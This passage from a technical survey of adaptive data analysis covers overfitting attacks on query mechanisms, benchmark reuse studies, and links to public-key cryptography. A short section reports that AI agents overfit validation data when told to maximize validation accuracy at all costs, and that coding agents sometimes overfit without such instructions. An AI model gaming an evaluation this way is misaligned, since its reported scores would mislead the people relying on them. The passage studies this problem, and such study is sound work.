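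The proof uses scores again, but the scores themselves become the overfitting query.

1. For each query the analyst draws a bias p between 0 and 1 and gives every point the mark 1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise.
2. After receiving the answer a, the analyst adds (a − p)·(c_i − p) to the score of every point i, where c_i is its mark.
3. An accurate answer is within about α of p, so the score of a point outside the sample is a random walk with steps of size at most about α. After k queries it is typically no larger than α√k.
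4. The combined score of the sample points rises by a constant amount per query. If the mechanism reports the plain sample average, for example, the rise is p(1 − p) on average, or 1/6 for a random p. After k queries the average sample point has a score of order k/n.
5. The analyst divides all scores by a little more than α√k and uses the result as a query. Its true average is close to 0, but its sample average is about (k/n)/(α√k) = √k/(αn).

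The sample average of this last query exceeds α whenever n is below √k/α², so the query overfits. As in Steinke and Ullman's attack, the analyst stops using a point once its score gets too high, which keeps the last query within its allowed range.

The bound also means that with n data points and k queries, the error α can't be much smaller than k^(1/4)/√n. For 10,000 points and 10,000 queries this is 0.1, and halving it takes four times as many points. If the mechanism doesn't have to satisfy post hoc generalization, the best known lower bound on the sample size is about √k/α, which would allow an error of 0.01 in the same example. Nobody knows whether a mechanism could achieve this by giving accurate answers while letting the analyst find overfitting queries. Lyu and Talwar made some progress with an attack that needs only about α²k rounds, with about 1/α² queries in each. They say that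 such an attack with a constant number of queries per round would settle the question.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

Several algorithms often analyze the same dataset, so it matters whether a guarantee survives when someone combines their outputs. Differential privacy survives, though its guarantee weakens gradually with each added algorithm. Nissim and colleagues proved that post hoc generalization may not survive. Their counterexample uses another one-time pad, whose key is the order of the sample.

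The order in which independent data points arrive is random and independent of which points they are. The order of 100 distinct points contains about 525 random bits, since there are 100! possible orders. An algorithm can use these bits as a key to encrypt the next ten points of the sample, if each point is 50 bits long. Its output alone is a random number, independent of which points are in the sample, so it can't help anyone find an overfitting query. A second algorithm publishes the first 100 points. This is also harmless if the sample is large, because 100 points have little influence on the sample average of any query.

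Anyone who has both outputs can read the key from the order of the published points and decrypt the next ten. A third algorithm can then encrypt further points with the order of all 110, and so on. The number of known points grows by a constant factor each time, so about log n algorithms are enough to reveal the whole sample. The query that is 1 on the sample and −1 elsewhere then has a sample average of 1 and a true average close to −1, which is almost the largest possible error. Yet each algorithm on its own has nearly the best possible post hoc generalization.

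This takes about log n steps because a one-time pad can't encrypt more bits than its key contains. If pseudorandom generators exist and the guarantee only has to hold against efficient analysts, two algorithms are enough. One publishes a small first part of the sample, and the other stretches the order of those points into a key long enough to encrypt the rest.

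## 2015–2026: analysts who are not adversaries

Hardt and Ullman suggested, based on their theorem, that the difficulty of preventing false discovery in large research collaborations "may be inherent", since no efficient mechanism can handle every series of adaptive queries. The obvious objection is that working researchers don't send encrypted queries. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, note that people had raised this objection for years without managing to define what makes an ordinary analyst harmless. Several definitions now exist, and under each one an efficient mechanism can guarantee more than it can against an arbitrary analyst.

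### Few rounds of adaptivity

Many analysts ask a lot of queries but seldom use the answers to choose later ones. An analysis has r rounds of adaptivity if its queries fall into r batches and each query depends only on answers to earlier batches. The voting example has k + 1 queries but only two rounds, because the analyst asks about all k attributes before using any of the answers. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* that this one extra round is enough to raise the worst-case error of the sample average from about √((log k)/n) to about √(k/n).

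Splitting the sample fixes this. The mechanism divides its n points into r equal parts and answers each batch from a part it hasn't used before. The queries in a batch then don't depend on the points that answer them, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the chance of any error above α to

2k·exp(−2α²n/r).

With 10,000 points, α = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure allowed, splitting the data guarantees accurate answers to about 2.4 million queries in total over ten rounds, but to only 23 if every query is its own round. In the voting example with 1,000 points, the analyst would learn the signs from 500 points, and the mechanism would test the classifier on the other 500 and report an accuracy of 50%, give or take about two points.

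Splitting works for up to about α²n/log k rounds, provided the mechanism can detect where each round begins. For constant α, an attack that uses n² queries to defeat every efficient mechanism therefore needs at least about n/log n rounds. Steinke and Ullman's attack doesn't need many more, because the analyst adapts its queries to the answers only when it accuses a new point, which happens at most about 3n times.

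Gaussian noise is better when there are many rounds. Its error is about k^(1/4)/√n regardless of the number of rounds, while the error from splitting is about √(r·(log k)/n). Ignoring constants, splitting has the smaller error as long as r·log k is below √k, which for 10,000 queries means up to about ten rounds.

### Counting rounds from the code

Before the analysis starts, the mechanism needs an upper limit on the number of rounds so that it can choose between these methods. Liu and colleagues wrote a tool, AdaptFun, that computes such a limit from the analyst's program without running it.

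1. AdaptFun draws a graph with one node for each assignment in the program, and marks the nodes that send a query to the data.
2. It links two nodes if one value may affect the other, either directly or by deciding which branch of the program runs.
3. It works out how often each assignment can run, as a formula in the program's inputs.
4. It looks for the route through the graph that passes the most queries without visiting any node more often than that assignment can run. The number of queries on this route is the estimated number of rounds.

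For a program that asks k separate queries in a loop and then one query that depends on the sum of their answers, the longest route passes through one query from the loop and then the final query. The estimate is therefore two, even though the program asks k + 1 queries.

The estimate never falls below the true number, but it can be too high. In one test program, two branches alternated inside a loop, but AdaptFun treated both as able to run on every iteration and reported about 2k rounds instead of k + 1. Its estimate was tight on most of the 25 test programs. AdaptFun analyzed a 502-line program in about a second, but it took too long to finish on three programs with complicated nested loops, so Liu and colleagues built a faster, less precise version for them.

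They then used the estimate to choose among splitting, Gaussian noise and Thresholdout. Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues used in their holdout experiment, is efficient and can answer a number of queries exponential in the size of the holdout set, provided that the analyst overfits the training set at most about n² times. This proviso is another restriction on the analyst, because an adversary could overfit with every query, though a careful analyst might rarely do so.

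Liu and colleagues choose a method by a rough rule that compares √q with r·√(log q), where q is the number of queries and r is the estimated number of rounds. They split the sample if √q is much larger, add Gaussian noise if it is much smaller, and use Thresholdout if the two are close. The table gives root-mean-square errors on simulated data for three of their 17 programs, with the size parameters set to 1,000.

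| Program | No protection | Splitting | Gaussian noise | Thresholdout | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round analysis | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.040 | Splitting |
| Logistic regression by gradient descent | 0.216 | 0.209 | 0.014 | 0.210 | Gaussian noise |
| Decision tree | 1.465 | 1.283 | 1.379 | 1.414 | Gaussian noise |

At this size the rule picked the best method, or one tied for best, for 15 of the 17 programs. It did worse when the parameters were only 10. For a program that repeats queries, it chose Gaussian noise, which raised the error from 0.75 to 6.01. The rule ignores the constants in the bounds, which matter most for small samples.

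### Analysts with fading memory

Some analysts react to every answer, so counting rounds doesn't help, but old answers gradually stop mattering to them. Zrnic and Hardt describe what an analyst knows by a state h, which is a list of numbers. An answer a changes the state to ψ(h, a), and the next query depends only on the state. They call an analyst λ-progressive if

‖ψ(h, a) − ψ(h′, a)‖ ≤ λ·‖h − h′‖

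for some λ below 1. If two analysts of this kind start from different states and receive the same answers, the distance between their states shrinks by at least the factor λ in every round.

The proof needs two more assumptions. A change in an answer may change the state by at most L times as much, and the states must lie on a grid with spacing Δ, as numbers stored in a computer do. Once the influence of an old answer falls below Δ, it disappears completely. If each answer is a single number, the state therefore depends only on about the last

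K = log( L/((1−λ)·λ·Δ) ) / log(1/λ)

answers. For L = 1 and Δ = 0.001, K is about 12 when λ = 0.5, 88 when λ = 0.9, and 1,150 when λ = 0.99.

The tree of rounded answers now stays small. If an answer can take b values, an arbitrary analyst's last query has up to b^k possible versions, but a progressive analyst's has only about b^K. A union bound over all k queries therefore has about k·b^K terms instead of b^k. Zrnic and Hardt conclude that rounded sample averages are accurate to within about √(K·(log k)/n), up to logarithmic factors. For a constant λ, this simple and efficient mechanism can answer exponentially many queries.

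They also consider conservative analysts, who give less and less weight to new answers, as in gradient descent with shrinking steps. Once the steps are small enough compared with Δ, further answers change nothing, so only the first K matter. Gaussian noise then gives an error of about (K·log k)^(1/4)/√n. Noise doesn't bring the same improvement for progressive analysts, because the effects of changing one data point can build up over many rounds until the analyst asks a completely different query.

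An analyst who sees only the last few queries and answers can still copy older answers into the text of each new query, and Zrnic and Hardt show that restricting the analyst's view in this way gives no protection in general. Protection requires the influence of older answers on new queries to fade. It doesn't fade in the voting example, where the analyst gives the first sign as much weight as the last, or in the fingerprinting attack, where the scores add up in the same way.

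Zrnic and Hardt compare their two kinds of analyst to people with recency bias and anchoring bias, but they don't measure whether researchers' knowledge behaves like this. The assumption seems doubtful for a whole research field, since anyone can look up an old result.

### What happens to reused test sets

Many machine-learning researchers develop models against the same few test sets, which offers a way to measure the harm from real analysts reusing data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image-recognition datasets, by following the original procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarizes the results: accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the models kept their ranking. Gains on the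 old images largely carried over to the new ones, so most of the fall probably came from differences between the image collections rather than overfitting.

Roelofs and colleagues avoided that difficulty in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) by studying over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see scores on a public leaderboard but the final ranking uses separate data. These data came from the same distribution, as Arora and Zhang note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

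*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews two of several possible explanations for these results, both from 2019. Mania and colleagues argued that competing models make very similar predictions, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer different queries. Feldman and colleagues showed that overfitting is harder when a classifier has to choose among many categories.

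More recent studies deliberately let the analyst use the test set. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings of a model and picked the best, once by its score on validation data and once by its score on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised average reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. When they tuned every model on the test set, only two pairs of neighbours in the five rankings changed places. But when they tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on validation data, that model overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. They describe random search as a weak form of adaptivity, and the theory also predicts small errors here, because the 30 settings in a run don't depend on earlier scores.

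Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed earlier tuning experiments for runs where continued tuning had led to a worse model. About 60% of runs showed no such harm. In the rest it was usually mild, though sometimes the final model was worse than the one the search had started with.

Bertran and colleagues used analysts that adapt much more. AI agents worked on eight machine-learning tasks for up to several hundred iterations and saw a validation score after each attempt. Their scores on untouched data stayed close to their validation scores. In a second experiment, the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far, and they did as well or slightly better. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million ways for a run to reach its seventh improvement. The union bound over these gives a margin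 of 4.7 points for 5,000 validation examples. A sharper inequality reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the same kind of counting to test the changes a self-improving agent makes to itself.

The same agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy at all costs. On several tasks the researchers also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Agents can also overfit without such instructions. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents improved a program on one part of a dataset, knowing that a hidden part existed. The error was 0.04 to 0.08 higher on the hidden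 part in four of the five runs, and 0.54 higher in the fifth.

### More than one way to be best

Blum and Hardt had offered another explanation for the good record of leaderboards. Their Ladder mechanism publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the best so far, so it needs only about log k test examples for k submissions. Researchers who ignore everything except clear improvements would get the same protection without the mechanism.

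Allouah and Duchi proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria and users may weight them as they like, because many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log k, the leaderboard needs about √k test examples, as many as arbitrary adaptive queries require.

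Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Each submission before the last was a random rule for choosing which of two existing models answered each question. The final submission took a majority vote of the rules that had done well, so only it depended on earlier results. When the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, the final submission came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials on average. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard published per-task scores for every submission except those that an earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary model development.

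### What the measurements say about the theorem

These studies neither contradict nor test the hardness theorem. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so n² is 100 million. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) puts the number of papers that reuse standard datasets in the thousands. Even if 10,000 papers had each scored 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the total number of model evaluations would be a tenth of n².

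The measurements are relevant to the plain sample average, which benchmarks report. For α = 0.1, the voting analyst defeats it after about n/10 queries, or 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Little overfitting in heavily reused benchmarks is therefore evidence that the people who built these models didn't behave like the voting analyst. It doesn't show that later analysts will be equally harmless, particularly if they gain from a high score.

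Hardt and Ullman are right that the obstacle is inherent if the goal is a guarantee for every analyst and every distribution. Someone who opens a dataset to strangers may want that guarantee. But the proof needs only one analyst and one family of distributions, so it doesn't show how often researchers in a field will overfit. The theorem also doesn't explain the simplest false findings, such as those in Freedman's regression, which takes only two rounds. Splitting the sample prevents that error with almost no extra computation.

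Anyone who relies on a weaker guarantee has to know that the analyst meets its conditions. A mechanism can enforce some of these conditions by requiring the analyst's code in advance and counting the rounds, or by stopping after a fixed number of reported improvements. It can't check whether an analyst's memory fades, or whether the analyst already knows the distribution, as the attacker in Hardt and Ullman's proof does.

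## 2016–2023: an analyst with no secret knowledge, and the need for public-key cryptography

In the attacks of Hardt and Ullman and of Steinke and Ullman, the analyst chooses the distribution and knows every key in it. But someone who already knows a distribution has no reason to ask questions about it. Elder (2016), in *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis*, gave the example of a machine-learning competition in which one entrant knows the distribution of the data. The organizers would not need to hide any data from that entrant, or even to hold the competition.

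The attacks also require the analyst's knowledge, because the analyst encrypts the queries with those keys. Perhaps an efficient mechanism could answer more than n² queries from an analyst who knew no more than the mechanism did.

### A prior that both players know

In Elder's version of the game, both players start with the same prior, a list of possible distributions with a probability for each. The true distribution is a random draw from this list, and neither player learns which one it is. The mechanism receives n data points as before. Elder puts no limit on either player's computing time.

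The natural replacement for the sample average is the posterior mean. After seeing the sample, the mechanism uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each distribution on the list. It then averages the query's answers under all these distributions, weighted by the updated probabilities.

The posterior mean withstands Blum and Hardt's version of the voting attack. Suppose each person in a population of a million has a yes/no label, and the mechanism and the analyst both know that the labels are independent coin flips. The mechanism sees the labels of 1,000 people, and the analyst combines random guesses into a vote that is right for 79% of them, so the sample average is 79%. The posterior mean is 50.03%, because the vote is expected to be right for only half of the other 999,000 people. The sample average fails because it doesn't account for the population being much larger than the sample,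 which both players know.

Later that year, Elder proved in *Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis Guarantees from Subgaussianity* (2016) that the posterior mean works well for the family of Dirichlet priors. A Dirichlet prior has the same effect as adding imaginary data points to the sample before taking averages. Elder's result gives adaptive queries the same bound on the probability of error that Hoeffding's inequality gives for queries fixed in advance. The bound holds in any dimension, and the mechanism doesn't have to add noise.

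This works because the analyst's only information about the distribution is the prior and the mechanism's answers, and the mechanism has both. For any given sample, the mechanism's updated probabilities therefore describe the true answer to a query correctly, however the analyst chose the query. Under a Dirichlet prior, these probabilities always put the true answer close to the posterior mean.

### Where the posterior mean fails

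Other priors can leave the mechanism uncertain in a way that the analyst can exploit. Suppose m bits describe each person, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd or even. Each informative data point eliminates half of the remaining possible rules. At some stage exactly two rules are left, and they give different labels to half of the population. The analyst then asks how often one of them gives the right label. The true answer is either 100% or 50%, but the posterior mean is 75%.

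To ask this question, the analyst has to find out which two rules are left. If the mechanism reports exact posterior means, the analyst can do this with about n queries, each about one person. Adding noise to the answers or rounding them carefully prevents this, and Elder showed that the mechanism can then answer exponentially many queries under this prior.

Elder then constructed a prior for which neither precaution is enough. The labels now follow an error-correcting code, and each data point also contains tosses of many coins with unknown biases. Each query is mainly about a coin that the analyst hasn't used before, but includes a small term that depends on one person's label. The mechanism's information about this label shifts the posterior mean by as much as one or two more heads would.

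The number of heads in the sample is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 8n, so a shift of one or two changes the distribution of the posterior mean only at its two ends, by a probability of order 1/n. No matter how a mechanism obscures the posterior mean, it must give low answers at one end and high answers at the other to be accurate. The shift therefore slightly changes how often its answers are low.

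Detecting a difference of order 1/n takes about n²·log n queries per person, and the code covers about n people. The probability that the mechanism is down to exactly two rules is only about 1/n, so the analyst repeats the attack on about n independent copies of the problem, for a total of order n⁴·log n queries.

This attack defeats every mechanism whose answers depend only on the query's prior and posterior means, with or without added randomness. It also defeats a Bayesian version of private multiplicative weights. But Elder points out that a mechanism could easily answer these particular queries by treating the labels and the coins as separate problems.

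### A sampler and an analyst who cannot communicate

In *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia asked what an efficient mechanism can do against an analyst without secret knowledge. They split the adversary into two algorithms. The sampler chooses the distribution and draws n data points for the mechanism, and the analyst asks the queries. The adversary is balanced if the sampler passes no information to the analyst.

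In their attack, everyone may know both algorithms, but not the algorithms' random choices. The sampler's program has the same role as Elder's prior, because it determines how likely each distribution is. The two models are equivalent for players with unlimited computing power. A program is more convenient when computing time matters, because it can be short and fast even if the list of distributions it might produce is exponentially long.

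Any guarantee against an analyst who knows the distribution also holds against one who doesn't, as Huh notes for a later mechanism. The Gaussian method therefore still answers about n² queries in the balanced model. The question is whether any efficient mechanism can answer more.

### Encrypting without a secret key

A balanced analyst can't use the private-key encryption of the earlier attacks, because the sampler generates the keys and doesn't share them.

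In public-key encryption, each user generates a public key and a matching secret key. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the secret key. The analyst needs only the public key, because the analyst encrypts marks and never has to decrypt them.

The sampler could therefore generate a key pair for each of the 2000n data points and store each secret key in its own point. The analyst would need all the public keys and could learn them only by querying the data, so every data point would have to contain the full list. With n = 10,000 and 128 bits per public key, the list would have 2.56 billion bits. The attack would work, but only on data of very high dimension, and it would leave open whether efficient mechanisms can answer more than n² queries about records of ordinary size.

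Identity-based encryption avoids the long list. All users share one master public key, and a sender encrypts a message using that key and the recipient's name. Boneh and Boyen, in *Secure Identity Based Encryption Without Random Oracles*, mention email addresses and telephone numbers as possible names. A central authority holds a master secret key and uses it to generate a separate secret key for each user. To send an encrypted message to a new colleague, an employee would need only the company's master public key and the colleague's email address.

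Adi Shamir proposed the idea in 1984, but the first schemes appeared only around 2000, and their security depended on assumptions that were not yet standard. In *Identity-based Encryption from the Diffie-Hellman Assumption* (2021), Döttling and Garg based such a scheme on either of two standard assumptions. One is that factoring large numbers is hard, and the other concerns the key exchange described below. Each key's length in their scheme grows in proportion to λ·log N, where N is the number of users and the security parameter λ sets how hard the encryption is to break. For 20 million users and λ = 128, that is about 3,200 bits, ignoring constants.

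### The balanced attack

The sampler generates the two master keys and a secret key sk_j for each number j from 1 to 2000n. Data point j is the triple (j, mpk, sk_j), where mpk is the master public key, and the distribution is uniform over these triples. The mechanism receives n of them. The analyst starts with no keys and proceeds as follows.

1. For each bit of the master public key, the analyst asks a query whose value at a data point is that bit of the key stored there.
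2. The analyst rounds the answers and puts the bits together to obtain mpk.
3. The analyst then runs Steinke and Ullman's attack with encrypted marks as before, except that it encrypts the mark of every point j under mpk and the name j, so that the mechanism needs sk_j to decrypt it.

The mechanism can't hide the public key from the analyst. Every data point contains the same key, so the true answer to each query in step 1 is exactly 0 or 1, and any accurate answer reveals the bit. If the mechanism gives an inaccurate answer, it loses the game at once.

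By step 3, the mechanism has more information about the distribution than the analyst does. Both have the master public key, but the mechanism also has the secret keys of its sample points. The analyst's only advantage is that it chose the marks.

Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia proved that if the identity-based encryption is secure, this attack makes every efficient mechanism fail with probability close to 3/4 or more. The attack takes Θ(n²) queries, meaning between two constant multiples of n², plus one for each bit of the master public key. For n = 10,000, n² is 100 million, and the key adds a few thousand queries. Each data point has about 6,400 bits, enough to hold its number and two keys.

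Apart from logarithmic factors, the dimension can grow as slowly as a small power of n, such as n^0.1. The n² limit therefore also applies to efficient mechanisms in the balanced model, at dimensions where a mechanism with unlimited time could answer exponentially many queries.

As in the earlier proof, the mechanism can't distinguish the ciphertexts for points outside the sample from encryptions of 0. But the codebreaker in that proof could make up new keys for the sample points. Here all secret keys come from one master key, so the codebreaker has to obtain the sample points' keys from the system it is trying to break. The security definition for identity-based encryption allows this, because it requires a message to one user to stay secret even if other users pool their keys, just as a group of employees shouldn't be able to read their manager's mail.

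Elder had heard of an early version of this idea in 2016 and was not persuaded. In Elder's view, it hid the old unequal attack behind a computational barrier, since the mechanism fails only because it lacks the time to work out the secret keys. The same is true of the 2023 attack. A mechanism with unlimited time could derive working secret keys from the master public key and decrypt every mark, so the attack can't limit unbounded mechanisms. This doesn't affect the theorem, which covers only efficient ones.

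The original objection still applies in a different form. The analyst no longer knows the distribution in advance, but after reading the public key it asks only queries whose true answers it already knows, because each true answer is the average of 2000n marks that the analyst chose and encrypted. A researcher who wanted to learn something would have no reason to ask such questions. The same feature also means that an attack of this kind can be used to build public-key cryptography.

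### How two strangers can share a secret

A key-agreement protocol lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret even when an eavesdropper hears every message. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the standard example in 1976.

Suppose the parties publicly choose the prime 23 and the base 5. One party secretly picks the exponent 3 and sends 10, the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23. The other secretly picks 7 and sends 17, the remainder for 5⁷. Each party then raises the number it received to its own secret exponent. Both 17³ and 10⁷ leave the remainder 14 when divided by 23, so 14 is the shared secret.

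The eavesdropper knows 5, 23, 10 and 17 and has to find 14, which is easy with such small numbers. The computational Diffie–Hellman assumption is that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem when the numbers are very large. It is one of the two assumptions behind Döttling and Garg's scheme.

Public-key encryption can be used directly for key agreement. One party sends its public key, and the other uses it to encrypt a random secret. Key agreement is therefore among the most basic tasks of public-key cryptography. If it is impossible, so are public-key encryption and identity-based encryption.

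### From an attack to a key agreement

Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia also proved a converse, that any efficient balanced adversary that works like the known attacks yields a key-agreement protocol, even if nothing in its queries looks like encryption. They say an adversary works like the known attacks if it has two properties.

- The analyst knows the true answer to its last query. More precisely, an efficient algorithm can estimate this answer from everything the analyst has seen and chosen, with an error of at most n^(−1/10), except with negligible probability.
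- A mechanism that has given sample averages up to that point can't answer the last query. No efficient algorithm that reads the queries and answers can come within 1/10 of the truth with probability noticeably above 1/4.

Both properties come from the attack on natural mechanisms. In that attack, the analyst assigns the marks and finally asks about points outside the recovered sample.

Two parties play the data-analysis game in public to agree on a secret. One plays the sampler and the mechanism, and the other plays the analyst.

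1. The first party runs the sampler, which produces a distribution. It draws two separate samples of n points, S and S′.
2. The second party runs the analyst and sends its first query.
3. The first party replies with the query's average on S. The second party passes this answer to the analyst and sends the next query, and so on until the last one.
4. The first party computes the average of the last query on S′.
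5. The second party computes the true answer that the analyst knows.

The two results are nearly equal. The last query depends on S but not on S′, so Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that its average on S′ is close to the true answer. The average on S would not be a reliable estimate, because the analyst designed the query to be misleading on S.

Suppose an efficient eavesdropper could work out this number from the messages. Then a mechanism could answer every query except the last with the sample average, and answer the last by running the eavesdropper's algorithm on the conversation so far. This mechanism would be efficient and would answer the last query correctly more often than the second property allows. So no such eavesdropper exists, and the number is a shared secret.

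For example, suppose the analyst in the identity-based attack ends with a query that is 0 on the points it has recovered and +1 or −1 on the others, where the +1s and −1s average to a secret number v. The first party ran the sampler, so it has the keys to decrypt the query's values on S′. With 10,000 fresh points, it typically finds v to within about 0.01. The eavesdropper has only the ciphertexts, and a random guess would be within 0.1 of v at most about a tenth of the time.

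The parties still have to turn two nearly equal numbers into the same bit. They publicly choose a random shift, and each party adds it to its number and rounds the result to a common grid. If the grid has steps of 0.1 and the numbers typically differ by 0.008, the rounded values differ about 8% of the time. Each party then writes its rounded value in binary, and they publicly choose a random set of positions. The secret bit is whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd. An eavesdropper who could predict this bit well for random sets of positions could reconstruct the whole rounded value. Repeating the protocol and combining the results makes disagreements negligible and reduces the eavesdropper's chance of guessing the bit to barely more than 50%.

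For this attack, the protocol is a roundabout way to use public-key encryption, since the first party could just send its public key. The theorem is useful because it also applies to attacks nobody has thought of yet. Any efficient balanced attack with these two properties would give a form of public-key cryptography.

The earlier attacks with private keys have both properties too, but they don't lead to key agreement. Their analyst needs the sampler's keys, so the two parties would have to share a secret before they started.

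Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia describe such balanced attacks as equivalent to public-key cryptography, which is right if the term is taken broadly. The two theorems are not exact converses, because the attack assumes identity-based encryption with short keys, while the other direction yields only key agreement, which may require weaker assumptions.

### No such attack on unbounded mechanisms

No key agreement can be secure against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. Such an eavesdropper can list all the private random choices that would have led the first party to send the messages it sent. It picks one at random and computes the secret the first party would have obtained from that choice. The messages are the only link between the two parties, so this secret matches the second party's as often as the first party's real secret does.

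Therefore, no balanced attack with the two properties can defeat every unbounded mechanism, because it would lead to a key agreement that cannot exist. The same reasoning applies directly to the game. Before answering the last query, an unbounded mechanism can list the random choices that would have led the analyst to ask exactly the queries it has received. It picks one of these choices at random and gives the answer that an analyst who made that choice would expect. In a balanced game, this answer is right as often as the real analyst's own estimate, which is almost always.

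The argument fails if the analyst chose the distribution, because the conversation is then not the only link between them. The one-time-pad attack, which limits unbounded mechanisms to about n² queries once the dimension exceeds n², works only if the analyst knows all the masks. Nobody has proved such a limit in the balanced model. Unlimited computing power may therefore help at every dimension above about log n, including those where it does not help against an analyst who knows the distribution.

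This result rules out one type of attack but doesn't provide a mechanism. The mechanism that imitates the analyst is safe only when the analyst already knows the answer to the query, and for most real questions the analyst doesn't. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia leave open whether an unbounded mechanism can answer exponentially many queries from every balanced adversary, regardless of the dimension. Elder's result achieves this only for Dirichlet priors.

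An attack with a different structure could still defeat all unbounded mechanisms. Elder's n⁴ attack lacks the first property, because the analyst who asks the last query doesn't know which of the two remaining rules is correct. The key-agreement argument doesn't apply to this attack, but so far the attack works only against mechanisms that rely on posterior means.

### Why public keys need a stronger assumption

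As far as anyone knows, the balanced attack requires more than one-way functions. One-way functions are also enough for digital signatures, but nobody has built key agreement from them.

It is hard even to state that key agreement can't be built from one-way functions, as *Constructing a Pseudorandom Generator Requires an Almost Linear Number of Calls* (2012) explains. Cryptographers believe that key agreement exists. If it does, the statement "if one-way functions exist, then key agreement exists" is true whether or not one-way functions help to build it. A negative result therefore has to be about methods of proof.

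In the late 1980s, Impagliazzo and Rudich found a way to do this in *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations*. They imagined a world in which everyone can consult a black box that computes a random permutation, a rule that pairs each input with a different output. Anyone can compute the permutation forward, but inverting it takes a huge number of queries to the box, even for someone with unlimited computing power. The box is therefore a perfect one-way function. But if P equalled NP, an efficient eavesdropper could break every key agreement in this world.

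Most proofs in cryptography use a one-way function only by computing its values, so they would also work with the black box. A proof of this kind that one-way functions yield key agreement would thus also prove that P ≠ NP.

A random box allows a weak form of key agreement, which Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s. Suppose the box has t² possible inputs. Each party tries t random inputs, and they publicly compare the outputs. With a probability of about 63%, they have an input in common, which becomes their secret. The eavesdropper sees the matching output but may have to try all t² inputs to find the secret. If each party makes a million attempts, the eavesdropper needs up to 10^12. *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* (2008) gives an attack that breaks any key agreement protocol based on a random box, using a number of attempts proportional to t². The parties can therefore gain at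 most a quadratic advantage, but security against all efficient eavesdroppers requires an advantage that grows faster than any polynomial.

These results are strong evidence, but they don't rule out a proof by other methods. The history of identity-based encryption is a reason for some caution. *Identity-Based Encryption in DDH Hard Groups* recounts that a 2012 result appeared to rule out identity-based encryption in a standard Diffie–Hellman setting, until Döttling and Garg presented their scheme in 2017. They avoided known impossibility results by using the internal details of the underlying cryptography, which a black-box proof can't do.

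In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name any algorithms. The n² theorem still holds as long as some identity-based scheme with short keys is secure.

Public-key cryptography might not exist even if one-way functions do. In that case, efficient mechanisms would still be limited to about n² queries against an analyst who knows the distribution, because that attack uses only private keys, but they might be able to answer more from a balanced adversary. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia ask whether someone can design such a mechanism by assuming that public-key cryptography doesn't exist, or find a balanced attack that uses only one-way functions. Their converse implies that an efficient attack of this kind would either lack one of the two properties or yield key agreement, which nobody has yet built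 from one-way functions.

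## 2021–2026: limits on memory in place of limits on time

The attacks described so far succeed because the mechanism has only n points from the distribution. In *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space*, Dinur, Stemmer and colleagues (2023) gave the mechanism access to the entire distribution but limited how much of it the mechanism could store. They showed that an efficient mechanism with memory for about n data points fails after about n² queries, the same limit as before.

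### Seeing everything, storing little

Their game changes only how the mechanism gets its information.

1. The analyst chooses the distribution.
2. The mechanism receives a complete description of the distribution and condenses it into a summary of at most s bits.
3. The mechanism then loses access to the description and has to answer k adaptive queries from the summary alone. It loses if any answer is off by more than 0.1.

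A random sample is one possible summary, so this mechanism can do everything an ordinary one can do with the same storage. It can also store the most useful points or some combination of all the points.

Dinur and colleagues proved that this freedom hardly helps. If secure encryption exists, one efficient analyst makes every efficient mechanism fail with probability above 2/3 whenever s is below a certain constant times λ√k, where λ is the length of the secret key in each data point. This threshold is about the space needed to store √k data points. The Gaussian method needs a sample of about √k points, so apart from constants and logarithmic factors, no efficient mechanism can use memory better than one that stores a random sample and adds noise to the averages.

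### Keys that survive a partial leak

The encrypted queries of the earlier attacks can't be reused directly, because the mechanism now has access to all N = 2000n keys before it writes its summary. The summary could contain half of each key for twice as many points, or facts about how different keys are related. The usual definition of secure encryption doesn't cover an attacker with such information.

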